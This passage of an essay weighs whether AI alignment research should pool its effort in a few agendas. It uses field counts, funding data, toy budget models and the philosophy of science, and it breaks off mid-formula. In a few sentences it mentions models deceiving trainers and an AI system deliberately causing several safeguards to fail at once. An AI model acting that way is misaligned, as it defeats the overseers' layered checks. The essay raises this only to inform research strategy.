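# The case for concentrating AI alignment research on a few agendas

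## The claim and the field it is about

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Researchers follow dozens of approaches, from studying the internals of neural networks to proving theorems about idealised agents, and they disagree about which will matter. One recurring idea is that the field would move faster if most of its people and money went to a few approaches, with shared tools, common standards and large teams. The usual reply is that nobody yet knows which approach is right, so an early choice could tie the field to a wrong one.

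### Alignment and its agendas

Many alignment researchers worry about supervision. Companies train today's models largely on people's judgements of their answers, which works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model produces hundreds of thousands of lines of code for a new AI system, along with an assurance that the design is safe, people have little basis for judging it. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the field in similar terms, as the question of how to build AI that does what people intend, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control, given that today's methods may fail on more capable systems.

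People disagree about what counts as alignment research. In June 2026 the forum post *PSA* said that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. It listed the Alignment Research Center (a theory group), one newly announced organisation, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independents. It classed most other work, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, risk assessment and policy, as indirect. A commenter who also counted work on current models arrived at a few hundred people. The choice of count affects any claim about concentration, because the field is clearly dispersed on the wide count, but the narrow count includes only a handful of groups, with little left to pool.

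A research agenda is a line of research with its own diagnosis of the problem, its own methods and its own idea of success. In practice the edges blur. The consultancy Arb Research, which publishes a yearly "shallow review" of technical AI safety, lets an agenda span many papers and organisations. Similar methods or similar aims may hold it together, or just the same circle of leaders and collaborators. The 2025 edition lists about 70 agendas, and three examples give an idea of the range:

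- Mechanistic interpretability, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines it, is the attempt to understand the computations behind a neural network's capabilities well enough to put that understanding to practical use.
- Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check themselves, for instance by having models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
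- Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what agency, goals and decisions are, which its researchers hope will hold for any powerful system, however engineers build it.

Interpretability researchers succeed when they correctly explain a model's computation. Agent foundations researchers want to prove theorems, which may be of no use to someone designing debates between models.

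Agendas also rest on different guesses about how hard alignment is. Arb Research labels each agenda by the range of difficulty at which it could help. "Iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of models' outputs that most AI companies do, is at the optimistic end. The case for it assumes, among many other things, that models will find it hard to deceive their trainers at the first attempt. Researchers in agent foundations are preparing for strong superintelligence and do not make that assumption. A funder who backs a few agendas is therefore also betting, knowingly or not, on how hard alignment is.

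### The argument for pooling effort

Concentration means that a large share of a field's people, money or attention goes to a few agendas. The case for it is a chain:

1. Alignment is a hard problem, and hard problems need depth, meaning years of work in which each result builds on earlier ones.
2. Depth needs tools and expertise that only a large group can build up. An agenda has a fixed cost, which it must pay before it produces anything useful.
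3. Time is short, because AI systems are improving quickly.
4. So the field should pool its effort in a few agendas instead of starting many that never get past the fixed cost.

A new interpretability group, whatever its size, needs software for reading a model's internal activity, computing power to run large models, and people who have learned from earlier mistakes which results to distrust. Three researchers with a one-year grant could spend most of the year putting these in place.

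Even so, the conclusion goes further than the premises, which directly support only the claim that an agenda below a certain size is not worth running. Concluding that there should be *few* agendas also requires assuming that the field is too small to bring many of them up to that size, which could be true one year and false a few years later if funding grows. It also requires assuming that somebody can pick the right agendas before the results are in, which is the assumption most opponents of concentration dispute.

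### Agendas, organisations, tools and standards

"Concentration" can refer to four things: how many agendas the field pursues, how many organisations employ its researchers, whether those researchers share tools (software, trained models, datasets, computing), and whether they share standards for what counts as a good result. People who argue about one of these often shift to another, although a field can easily be concentrated in one sense but not in the others.

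Iterative alignment is one agenda pursued by many organisations. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on it "in some sense", spread over competing companies, with no leader. *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment* proposes the opposite arrangement, in which a single institute houses many lines of research. It would employ hundreds to thousands of researchers and have computing to rival the top companies, but small specialised teams would pursue their own ideas. Resolution, a nonprofit that received $160 million in 2026, likewise plans a portfolio of research areas within one organisation. Tools can spread without agreement about agendas, as when rival groups use the same public set of sparse autoencoders (small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as features people can interpret). Researchers could also agree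 on a standard test for detecting deception while using quite different methods to pass it.

An argument for one kind of concentration may therefore not support another. For example, the high price of computing is a reason to share computers, but not to drop agent foundations research, which needs few of them. If nobody can compare results across groups, a common standard would fix that more directly than merging the groups.

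Shared tools can even count against having few agendas. If a common facility lets everybody share one fixed cost, small agendas become viable and the second premise of the chain becomes much weaker. This depends on the tools being general. Software built for one agenda lowers only that agenda's costs, which may draw newcomers to it. This is one route to lock-in, where an approach stays dominant because others have already invested in it.

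UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund pooled from several partners. Its first round went to 60 projects. OpenAI, one of the partners, says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it contributed $7.5 million because the field needs more diverse research and ideas from outside the leading companies.

### Who has argued for what

The chain above is an assembly. The people closest to it each supply some of the links, and several of them reject others.

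In 2023, before he joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner called for much larger alignment efforts. He accepted an estimate of 300 full-time researchers in technical AI safety, against perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning, and said OpenAI's team working on supervising superhuman systems had about seven people. He was unhappy with all the main agendas. He compared interpretability to doing basic physics research next to a reactor that is about to start, and work on decision theory seemed to him too remote from real models. He considered scalable oversight the nearest thing to a plan but thought it should be the fallback. He wanted billion-dollar efforts as ambitious as the Moon landing or Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped COVID-19 vaccines into use. This is an argument for putting more money and stronger researchers on the central problem, and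 less clearly one for having fewer agendas. Aschenbrenner said he was glad that all the existing work was happening, and he objected to scalable oversight as the *only* plan.

Lauren Greenspan's 2025 proposal is more about structure. She borrows the term "big science", which Alvin Weinberg coined in 1961 for research that needs large budgets, heavy infrastructure and wide collaboration. She argues that AI safety has no central infrastructure, unifying goal or foundational science of its own. Independent researchers can mostly afford to study only models on the scale of GPT-2, from 2019, while companies hold the large models and have become more secretive about them. Greenspan would like shared facilities modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. But she wants the common goal to be broad enough to accommodate many ideas, and she worries that industry or government will impose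 a narrow one too early. She would start with small collaborations between disciplines, which would grow together over time. In the four-way distinction, she supports concentrating tools but opposes narrowing agendas.

Chris van Merwijk, in *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, comes closest to setting out the whole chain of reasoning. He imagines that leading AI scientists take the danger seriously only when some laboratory is months or a few years from building artificial general intelligence, and that a very large alignment effort follows. Research before that point should help the field converge on an approach that the large effort can quickly refine and scale up. Van Merwijk says he is not arguing that such a project is likely or desirable. In his scenario, research produces the convergence before the large funding arrives, which might not be the order an impatient funder wants.

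Other comparisons with famous projects are about effort in general. Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, compares current work with the Apollo programme and finds it short of both rigour and resources, with about 100 times as much invested in AI capabilities as in alignment. This comparison doesn't imply that the field should pursue fewer than seventy agendas.

Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, makes the most direct case against concentration. In *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Kidd (2023) wants more agendas pursued in parallel, with "decorrelated failure modes", meaning that they should fail for different reasons so that one wrong assumption does not defeat them all. He also regards the field as pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet share concepts, methods and standards of good work, and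 he concludes that it needs more plans, especially for the worst case.

Kidd also appeals to short timelines, but concludes that more teams should work at once, because the existing teams may not have enough years to take the necessary steps one after another. Whether short timelines favour pooling or parallel work depends on which part of the research is slow. Pooling saves time if the slow part is building up tools and skill, while parallel searches are faster if it is finding out which approach works at all. Neither side can assume the answer, which may well differ between interpretability, with its heavy engineering, and agent foundations.

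Kidd also thinks organisations should stay small, because one that outgrows its capacity to manage research dilutes its vision. His example is Redwood Research, a laboratory that shrank partly because it could not hire or train enough research managers. He says the scarce people are "research leads", who can take responsibility for a view of the danger and a plan for dealing with it, while engineers and other contributors are much easier to train or hire. If he is right, money alone will not produce a good large team. A defender of concentration might answer that junior researchers should gather around the few existing leads because leads are scarce. Kidd would rather use mentorship to produce more of them. His memo is a list of discussion points, most of them a line long, and it offers examples more than evidence. It also dates from May 2023, when the field had far less money.

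### How the field spreads its effort now

Alignment research appears to be spread across many agendas, but unevenly. The 2025 review from Arb Research links to about 800 items, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Part of the rise comes from a more thorough search, and the reviewers estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year. The review lists 44 outputs for sparse coding (the agenda built around sparse autoencoders), 33 for reverse engineering networks, and three for causal abstractions (matching a network to a simpler algorithm that people can follow). The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and admit that they mostly catch work that is easy to write up as a paper. An agenda with few listed outputs may therefore be small, or its work may be slow or private.

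A separate dataset from July 2026 gives a longer view, with 323 documented events from 2005 to June 2026 alongside yearly counts of papers. It contains 34 papers on mechanistic interpretability and closely related methods for 2020 and 657 for 2025, a nineteenfold rise. That looks like a field converging on a favourite. But the rest of the field was growing too:

| Year | Interpretability papers | AI safety papers overall | First as a percentage of second |
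|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | 20% |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | 19% |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 14% |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 12% |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 17% |

Relative to AI safety as a whole, interpretability was no larger in 2025 than in 2021. The percentages are rough because the interpretability and AI safety counts come from separate keyword searches, and a paper counted in one may not be counted in the other. The dataset's compiler treats all such counts as proxies and trusts trends more than exact values. Still, anyone who cites the growth in interpretability papers as a sign of concentration has to account for the growth in AI safety papers overall.

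The number of organisations has grown, with 24 founded in 2024, the most of any year in the dataset, and seven in 2025. Many of the new ones were specialist groups of one to five people working on interpretability, AI security or monitoring models' written reasoning. The compiler warns that event counts partly reflect search effort, and recent years were searched much more closely than early ones, so 2024 may stand out less than the counts suggest. New groups continue to bring their own agendas. RESI, a nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers, wants to define safety properties precisely and then design mechanisms that guarantee them, and it presents this as distinct from interpretability, evaluation and alignment training.

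Of $763.6 million in itemised grants, only $1.04 million, or about 0.14%, was explicitly labelled as interpretability funding. Field-building, which includes fellowships and large government programmes, took $326.1 million. These figures do not show that interpretability is underfunded, because about $83.6 million of the total has no specific direction attached, and a fellowship counted as field-building may well pay for interpretability research. Some of the government entries are announced budgets covering several years, not money already spent. Venture capital is counted separately and includes a single $50 million investment in the interpretability company Goodfire, almost fifty times the grant figure.

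These totals are also going out of date. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has long been the field's main philanthropic funder. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its commitments for 2026 alone would then exceed the total of all the itemised grants in the dataset. Most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026, including more than $70 million for Redwood Research, so money is becoming concentrated in larger organisations. But it has also set up a programme to find founders for new organisations, and its policy doesn't obviously favour fewer agendas.

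The largest gap in the grant data is AI companies' spending on their own alignment research, and the little public information about it is inconsistent. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the people working on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, a commentary on her column, gives her tally as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, and notes that the tally does not define a safety role. Arb Research assigns more people than that to iterative alignment alone.

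The one snapshot of computing use comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6% of the computing the company used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported. This percentage can't be converted into dollars because the research share of the company's spending is unknown. But Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure, for all purposes, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about thirteen times the sum of every itemised grant in the dataset. A foundation that concentrated its grants would steer only part of the field, and the companies would go on choosing agendas for their own researchers.

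## The arithmetic of dividing a research budget

A funder with a fixed budget and a list of agendas that might work must decide whether to back one, a few or many. The best choice depends on how well the work within an agenda divides among people, how predictable its duration is, how much it costs to start, and whether the agendas would fail for the same reason. Nobody knows these quantities precisely for alignment, but simple models can show which matter most and roughly at what values the best choice changes.

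### Whether alignment researchers "stack"

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for theoretical work on alignment, argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish the job in about a quarter of the time. He based this on his own impression of the field. He wrote that people with enough skill and drive to push in a promising direction choose a new one, which does not shorten anyone else's work. His example was Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's most influential researchers, whose programmes in his view gain nothing from each other.

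He added a toy model in which every such researcher has a vision that would succeed, but only after 30 years of study along that path. The field then finishes 30 years after the first of them started, however many others join.

This weakens the case for both concentrating and spreading out. If people can't speed each other up, a large team on one agenda wastes most of its members' effort, but in the toy model a hundred separate agendas are no faster than one either. Soares concluded that the scarce resource is calendar time. In another post he imagined that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research, of which 900 can be divided among many people working at once. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. The field would finish just in time if artificial general intelligence were 26 years away, but would fail if it were 24 years away,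 even with the other 900 person-years of work done.

Several people replied by changing the assumptions. One pointed out that most research directions probably lead nowhere, and that nobody can tell which until someone has tried them. If so, spreading people across more directions makes it more likely that someone is working on a good one. The 30-year model leaves out this benefit because it assumes that every vision succeeds.

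Another reply was that the 30 years could be an average rather than a fixed time. Suppose the time an approach takes follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of a breakthrough next year is the same however long people have already been working. If one researcher needs 30 years on average, four researchers on four separate approaches have four independent chances each year, and the first success arrives after an average of 7.5 years. If all four join one approach and work four times as fast, the average is also 7.5 years.

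Predictability and divisibility are different, so the table varies them separately. It shows the average wait for a first success with four researchers, assuming every approach eventually works.

| Work that one approach needs | Four separate approaches | Four people on one approach |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 years, and people can't divide it | 30 years | 30 years |
| Exactly 30 years, and it divides perfectly | 30 years | 7.5 years |
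| 30 years on average, unpredictable, and people can't divide it | 7.5 years | 30 years |
| 30 years on average, unpredictable, and it divides perfectly | 7.5 years | 7.5 years |

Pooling comes out ahead only when the work is both predictable and easy to divide, which sounds more like engineering than research. But the exponential assumption is also extreme, because it implies that earlier work on an approach doesn't help. Suppose instead that an approach has two unpredictable stages that average 15 years each, and that the second can't begin until the first ends. Four researchers working separately would now wait an average of about 12 years for the first success, while four who divide every stage perfectly would still need only 7.5. The claim that hard problems need depth therefore supports pooling, because a team gains more over researchers working separately when more steps build on one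 another, as long as the team can divide each step.

Interpretability is the usual example of an agenda whose work can be divided among many researchers. A large model has many internal components, and different people can study different ones with the same methods. Soares partly agreed. He thought a large group of researchers would be most clearly useful for studying an existing artificial mind with good transparency tools, although he doubted that the field would get that far. He thought large groups would be least useful for work that needs the right concepts for thinking about minds, where progress might even have to wait for a generation that grew up with the previous, half-right framework. On this view, large teams suit interpretability much better than agent foundations. Hiring many people for agent foundations would be a poor use of money, but that doesn't mean the field should drop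 it.

One commenter suggested measuring the quality of the best result instead of the time to reach it. If the value of research directions is heavy-tailed, so that a few are worth far more than the rest, then the expected value of the best one keeps rising as people try more of them. In a simulation, the commenter found that the rise was roughly linear, but that holds only for very heavy tails. For a Pareto distribution, which is a standard heavy-tailed distribution, the best of n draws grows roughly as n^(1/α), where a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α just above 1, the growth is close to linear, but with α = 2, doubling the best result takes four times as many directions. The commenter also granted Soares's main point that if every direction needs a minimum time to produce results, trying more directions doesn't shorten that time.

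### What it costs to work together

Someone else in the discussion thought Soares's standard was unrealistic, since quadrupling a team rarely makes the work go four times as fast. Software engineers call this problem Brooks's law, after Fred Brooks, who wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because newcomers need time to learn the project and take up the time of those who teach them. The number of pairs who might need to talk also grows faster than the team. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 15 for a team of six and 66 for a team of twelve. But Brooks called his law an "outrageous oversimplification", and a manager can split the work into well-separated modules so that most pairs never need to talk.

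Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) tried to measure the loss in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, using 201 open-source projects on GitHub with teams of 2 to 1,711 people. They sampled small and large projects about equally, because a random sample would have consisted almost entirely of small ones. They measured how much code each team changed per member over 42-week periods. Doubling a team's size was associated with a 22% to 30% fall in average output per member, after they allowed for how many colleagues' code each developer worked on and how much of the editing was to other people's code. Total output therefore still rose by 40% to 56%, compared with the 100% rise expected if output per member had stayed the same.

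Earlier studies of similar data had disagreed, and some found that larger teams were more productive per head. Gote and colleagues put this down partly to careless selection of projects, and their own finding that larger teams were less productive per head held whichever measure of productivity they used. But *Oops!...I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated three earlier studies of software projects with four different tools for extracting project histories, and the conclusion of one study changed with the tool. Even if the effect of team size is real in open-source software, it may not carry over to research. Changed code is a crude measure of output even for programmers. In open-source projects, anyone who contributes during the period also counts as a member, and big projects may attract more occasional contributors. Team size alone explained less than 15% of the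 variation in productivity, so who is on the team and how they work together must matter much more.

Coordination overhead falls on teams rather than agendas, since a field could pursue a single agenda through twenty small groups that rarely talk to each other. Brooks's law is therefore a reason to doubt large organisations but no particular reason to want many agendas.

### An illustration with twelve units of effort

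Fixed costs are relevant to how many agendas to fund. The model below illustrates this with invented numbers, so only the direction of its results is worth taking seriously.

A funder has 12 units of effort and splits them equally among k agendas. Each agenda has a 30% chance of being viable, which means that it would work if people put enough into it. Otherwise it is a dead end, whatever anyone spends. An agenda that receives x units first has to spend a fixed cost F on tools and training, and its chance of success is then

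p = 0.3 × (1 − e^(−(x − F)/6))

or zero if x is smaller than F. The part in brackets is the chance that a viable agenda succeeds with the effort it has left. Six productive units bring that chance to 63% and twelve bring it to 86%, so returns diminish. If the agendas are independent of each other, at least one of them succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For example, suppose two agendas each receive 6 units and spend 2 on tools, leaving 4 productive units each. A viable agenda with 4 productive units succeeds 49% of the time, and multiplying by 0.3, the chance that an agenda is viable, gives a 14.6% chance per agenda. Both fail with probability 0.854 × 0.854, or 73%, which leaves a 27% chance that at least one succeeds. The table repeats this calculation for other numbers of agendas and for two other assumptions about tools.

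| Number of agendas | No fixed cost | Each agenda pays 2 units for its own tools | All agendas share tools that cost 2 units in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 34% | 27% | 31% |
| 3 | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 17% | 35% |
| 12 | 43% | 0% | 38% |

When starting an agenda costs nothing, a funder does better by dividing the budget among several. Each agenda has a 70% chance of being a dead end, so a funder who backs only one has at most a 30% chance of success, even with unlimited money. The first units spent on an agenda are also the most productive.

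When each agenda has to buy its own tools, funding two is best. With four, each agenda has only one unit left to spend on research, and with six or more, none has anything left after the fixed cost. *Government Expenditure on Research Plans and their Diversity* (2019) describes the same mechanism in a theoretical model of researchers competing for public money. When plans have a fixed starting cost, the government may be unable to afford some of them, and researchers who expect a loss don't apply.

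This is the model's strongest result for concentration, but it depends on the fixed cost of tools and on how likely each agenda is to be viable. Three agendas are very slightly better than two if tools cost 1 unit per agenda, and one is best if they cost 3. If they cost 2, one agenda beats two once the chance that any given agenda is viable exceeds about 68%. People who want to concentrate on one approach may be that confident in it, in which case the argument should be about their confidence rather than economies of scale.

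Coordination costs shift the comparison slightly back toward two agendas. If each unit is one person, and a team of twelve produces 22% to 30% less per head than a team of six, as in the GitHub data, the larger team does the work of 8.4 to 9.4 people. The chance of success for one large agenda then falls from 24% to about 20% or 21%, while the chance for two teams of six on two agendas stays at 27%. Dividing one agenda between two independent teams would avoid some of this loss, but would mean paying for tools twice if the teams didn't share them.

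If tools still cost 2 units per agenda but the budget grows from 12 units to 24, three and four agendas do about equally well, at 47%. With 48 units, the best number is seven, at 72%. The best size for an agenda stays between about six and eight units, so the best number of agendas rises roughly in line with the budget. A minimum size for agendas therefore keeps their number low only while money is short. Coefficient Giving expects its commitments in 2026 to be about six times what they were in 2024. If fixed costs have not risen as quickly, advice to concentrate that was right two years ago may be wrong now.

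The model also assumes that the funder decides everything at the start. In practice, a funder can try several agendas and drop the bad ones. Suppose, optimistically, that once 2 units have been spent on an agenda's tools, everybody can see whether it is viable. The funder could start three agendas for 6 units and put the other 6 into whichever turn out to be viable. At least one of the three is viable 66% of the time, and 6 more units then lead to success 63% of the time. The overall chance of success is 42%, compared with 27% for a funder who has to commit in advance. The funder still concentrates under this plan, but only after the test. Cheap, early and trustworthy tests of whether an agenda can work would therefore be very valuable. Without them, a funder who concentrates is mostly guessing which agendas are viable.

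### Shared tools and shared ideas

The last column of the table supports the case for shared infrastructure. With shared tools, four agendas have a 35% chance of at least one success, about double the 17% when each buys its own. Sharing makes no difference to a single agenda, since it has to pay the 2 units either way. So anyone who argues for both a common facility and fewer agendas needs a further argument for having fewer agendas.

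The calculation assumes that shared tools only lower costs, but people who use the same software and read the same results may also come to favour the same ideas. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) models this problem. In one of its applications, a firm pools its analysts' reports and technical reviews, ranks its research projects better, and then sends too much of its laboratory capacity to the top project. In the main version of the model, the expected number of distinct proposals falls from about 6.2 when nobody copies to about 1.4 when the copying rate is 0.95. The suggested remedy is to keep sharing information but manage the portfolio, for example by reserving capacity for minority hypotheses or crediting people for what they add to everyone else's coverage. The model assumes the copying rate, which nobody can observe directly, so the figures don't show how much duplication to expect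 in a real field.

Researchers have run some experiments on this, because AI agents can now do certain kinds of alignment research and several teams of them can work on the same problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave teams of nine agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents worked in parallel and shared their findings and code. Their score ran from 0, no better than the weak supervisor, to 1, as good as training on the correct answers. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work. This is a kind of stacking, on a problem where a computer can score every attempt.

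Wen and colleagues ran the team of nine agents in two ways. In one, they gave each agent a different research direction to start from, and in the other they gave no directions. The agents without assigned directions soon crowded into a few ideas, such as having the strong model train on its own outputs. The team with assigned directions improved faster and finished with a higher score. So sharing did narrow the search, but assigning different directions at the start was enough to prevent this.

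A later experiment gives less support to diversity. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of five agents try to reduce ten known faults in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth). The agents shared a forum, a literature survey and a leaderboard. The range of ideas stayed about level or shrank slightly while scores kept rising, and teams that explored more broadly did not do better. Thirty runs that started from ideas written by experienced human researchers did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

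One possible explanation is that the two problems differ. The ten faults already have a large literature and known types of remedies, so there may be less to gain from trying unusual approaches. Supervising a strong model with a weak one is a more open problem. The first experiment also appears to compare only one team with another. In the second, nobody deliberately set the breadth of the search, so a correlation could miss its effect.

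Both experiments differ greatly from choosing among alignment agendas. The agents got a score after each attempt, and a training run took the second group's agents about half an hour. A human research agenda may go for years without comparable feedback. All the agents in a team were also copies of the same model, which probably makes their ideas more alike than those of nine people. A high score also didn't guarantee a useful method. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on a production model at Anthropic, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

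### Agendas that fail together

The illustration has so far treated the agendas as independent, and most of the benefit of spreading the budget comes from that independence. Suppose instead that they all rest on one assumption, so that either all of them are viable or none is. If each needs 2 units for its own tools, the chance of success is 24% with one agenda, 22% with two, and 15% with four. The second agenda no longer helps when the first is a dead end, but it still costs 2 units to set up. If the agendas share tools, the chance is 24% for any number of them, so spreading the budget makes no difference.

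Real agendas are presumably somewhere between independent and identical. In the version with separate tools, two agendas do better than one as long as the correlation between their viability is below about 0.55. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) finds a similar pattern in a model of a planner who divides money between two technologies that get cheaper with experience. When shocks to their costs become more correlated, diversifying helps less and the planner's best portfolio becomes more specialised. Twenty agendas that share a mistaken premise may give a field much less protection than three that do not, which is why Kidd asked for "decorrelated failure modes" and not just more agendas.

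People who work separately may still make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this for software in the 1980s, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Engineers had proposed running several independently written versions of a critical program and using the majority answer, on the theory that two versions would hardly ever fail on the same input. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran a million random test cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

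The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the test cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. Eight versions failed together on two of the test cases. The early analysis found that all the common faults involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching alone does not explain them. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not on a machine with limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The programmer with the most experience of such systems made several of the same mistakes as others.

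Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead many people to make similar mistakes. If that holds for alignment, funding more groups will not by itself make their failures independent. However, their programmers all worked from one specification, whereas alignment agendas often start from different ideas of what the problem is. Knight and Leveson also concluded only that voting among program versions is less reliable than independence would imply, not that it is useless.

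*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find out which alignment approaches would fail together. Dung and Mai consider "defence in depth", which means layering several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. They note that adding layers would provide no extra protection if every technique had exactly the same failure modes. The same arithmetic applies to a funder's portfolio, where a second agenda is worth including only if it can succeed when the first does not.

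One paper considers seven alignment techniques and seven ways such techniques could fail, and uses argument to assess how far the failure modes overlap. It concludes that the conventional methods AI companies are known to use are not independent, because they all tend to fail at once in certain fairly foreseeable scenarios. A company that layers several of them may therefore have little more than one safeguard.

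In the October 2025 preprint of their study, Dung and Mai recommend that, once better analyses of failure modes exist, researchers prioritize techniques whose failures are largely uncorrelated with those of the leading techniques. That could mean funding an agenda with a lower chance of success than its rivals because it could still work if they all failed. The advice concerns which agendas to fund, so a funder could follow it while choosing only a few.

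The paper acknowledges that its analysis is exploratory and covers a sample of techniques and failure modes. The entries come from reasoning about how each technique works, not from observing systems that failed. A list of shared failure modes also doesn't measure how strongly failures are correlated. Two techniques might share six failure modes that hardly ever occur and differ on the one that usually does, which would make them nearly independent in practice. The reverse is also possible. And a system that is trying to get past its safeguards may be able to cause several failures at once that would never coincide by accident, a possibility that a comparison with aircraft parts or radar programs leaves out.

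In the illustration, funding two agendas with separate tools was worthwhile if their correlation was below about 0.55. No study has estimated this correlation for any pair of alignment agendas. A grid of seven techniques against seven failure modes isn't enough to estimate it, but can help a funder avoid the most obvious duplicates.

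## How a research community can settle on the wrong approach

The budget model assumed a single funder who divides up all the effort. In most sciences nobody has that much control. Researchers choose their own problems, and they notice what their colleagues choose and how it turns out. Philosophers of science and economists have studied the effects, and their work partly supports both sides. Shared commitments let a community go deeper than its members could alone, but they can also leave everyone on the worse of two approaches, even if each person chose sensibly.

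### Depth through shared assumptions

The classic argument for depth comes from Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He used "normal science" to mean the everyday work of researchers who share a paradigm, which they take for granted and learn mostly from solved problems in textbooks. Most of them spend their careers on what he called mopping up. They measure known quantities more precisely, bring theory and observation closer together, and extend the theory to cases it has left unclear. Kuhn granted that this drastically narrows their vision, but he thought it essential to progress because it makes scientists study a small range of problems "in a detail and depth that would otherwise be unimaginable".

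One of his examples is the motion of the moon. In the eighteenth century, scientists repeatedly failed to derive it from Newton's laws, and some proposed changing the law of gravity at short distances. The community kept the law, and in 1750 someone showed how to apply it successfully. A field that dropped its framework after every failure would have missed the solution. Another example is Charles Coulomb's measurement of electrical force. Earlier researchers had used ordinary pan balances and found no consistent pattern. Coulomb already thought of electricity as particles acting on each other at a distance, so he knew which force to look for and could build special apparatus to measure it.

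Kuhn's account of paradigms supports the claim that hard problems need depth, but it gives less support to choosing an agenda and funding it heavily. His paradigms start from an achievement, such as Newton's, that most of a field accepts as a lasting solution to some important problems. A funder can pay people to share an agenda without any such achievement, but Kuhn gives no reason to expect their work to reach the same depth. Much of the disagreement about concentration is about whether any alignment agenda has produced such an achievement.

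Kuhn also argued that a paradigm leads researchers to choose puzzles, which he defined as problems they can assume have a solution. He thought this could insulate them from socially important problems that they cannot express with the paradigm's concepts and instruments. He believed these restrictions loosen once the paradigm stops working, but that safeguard may be weak in alignment. Researchers could go on solving puzzles about today's models while the failure that matters appears only in a much more capable system, which they cannot test yet.

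Paul Feyerabend, another philosopher of science, wanted scientists to deliberately keep incompatible theories alive, because the failures of an accepted theory often become visible only when it is compared with a rival. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated this using the eighteenth-century dispute about burning. According to the phlogiston theory, a burning object releases a substance and should get lighter, while the oxygen theory predicts that it takes something up and gets heavier. In a simulated world that fitted the oxygen theory, eight agents observed how much gas was absorbed and eight observed the change in weight.

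When the agents told each other only what they would predict under each theory, the gas observers kept favouring phlogiston. When they also told each other how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. If research communities work similarly, interpretability researchers and agent foundations researchers could read each other's results for years without changing their minds about which agenda is better, unless they also shared their overall judgements. However, the simulated agents had only two theories to consider, and one was clearly closer to the truth.

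### Dividing workers between two methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) starts from the same dispute. He supposes that one morning in 1787 the evidence favoured phlogiston over oxygen by 0.51 to 0.49, and that an experiment at noon reversed the numbers. If all chemists followed the evidence, they would all work on phlogiston in the morning and all switch to oxygen soon after noon. Each chemist would be reasonable, but the community would be badly run, because it should have people working on both theories when the evidence is so close.

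Kitcher's main example is a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork, and everybody agrees that crystallography is likelier to work. If n chemists use a method, its chance of success is

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the most that any number of chemists could achieve with that method, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed. With N chemists in total, the best number to put on the likelier method is

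n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

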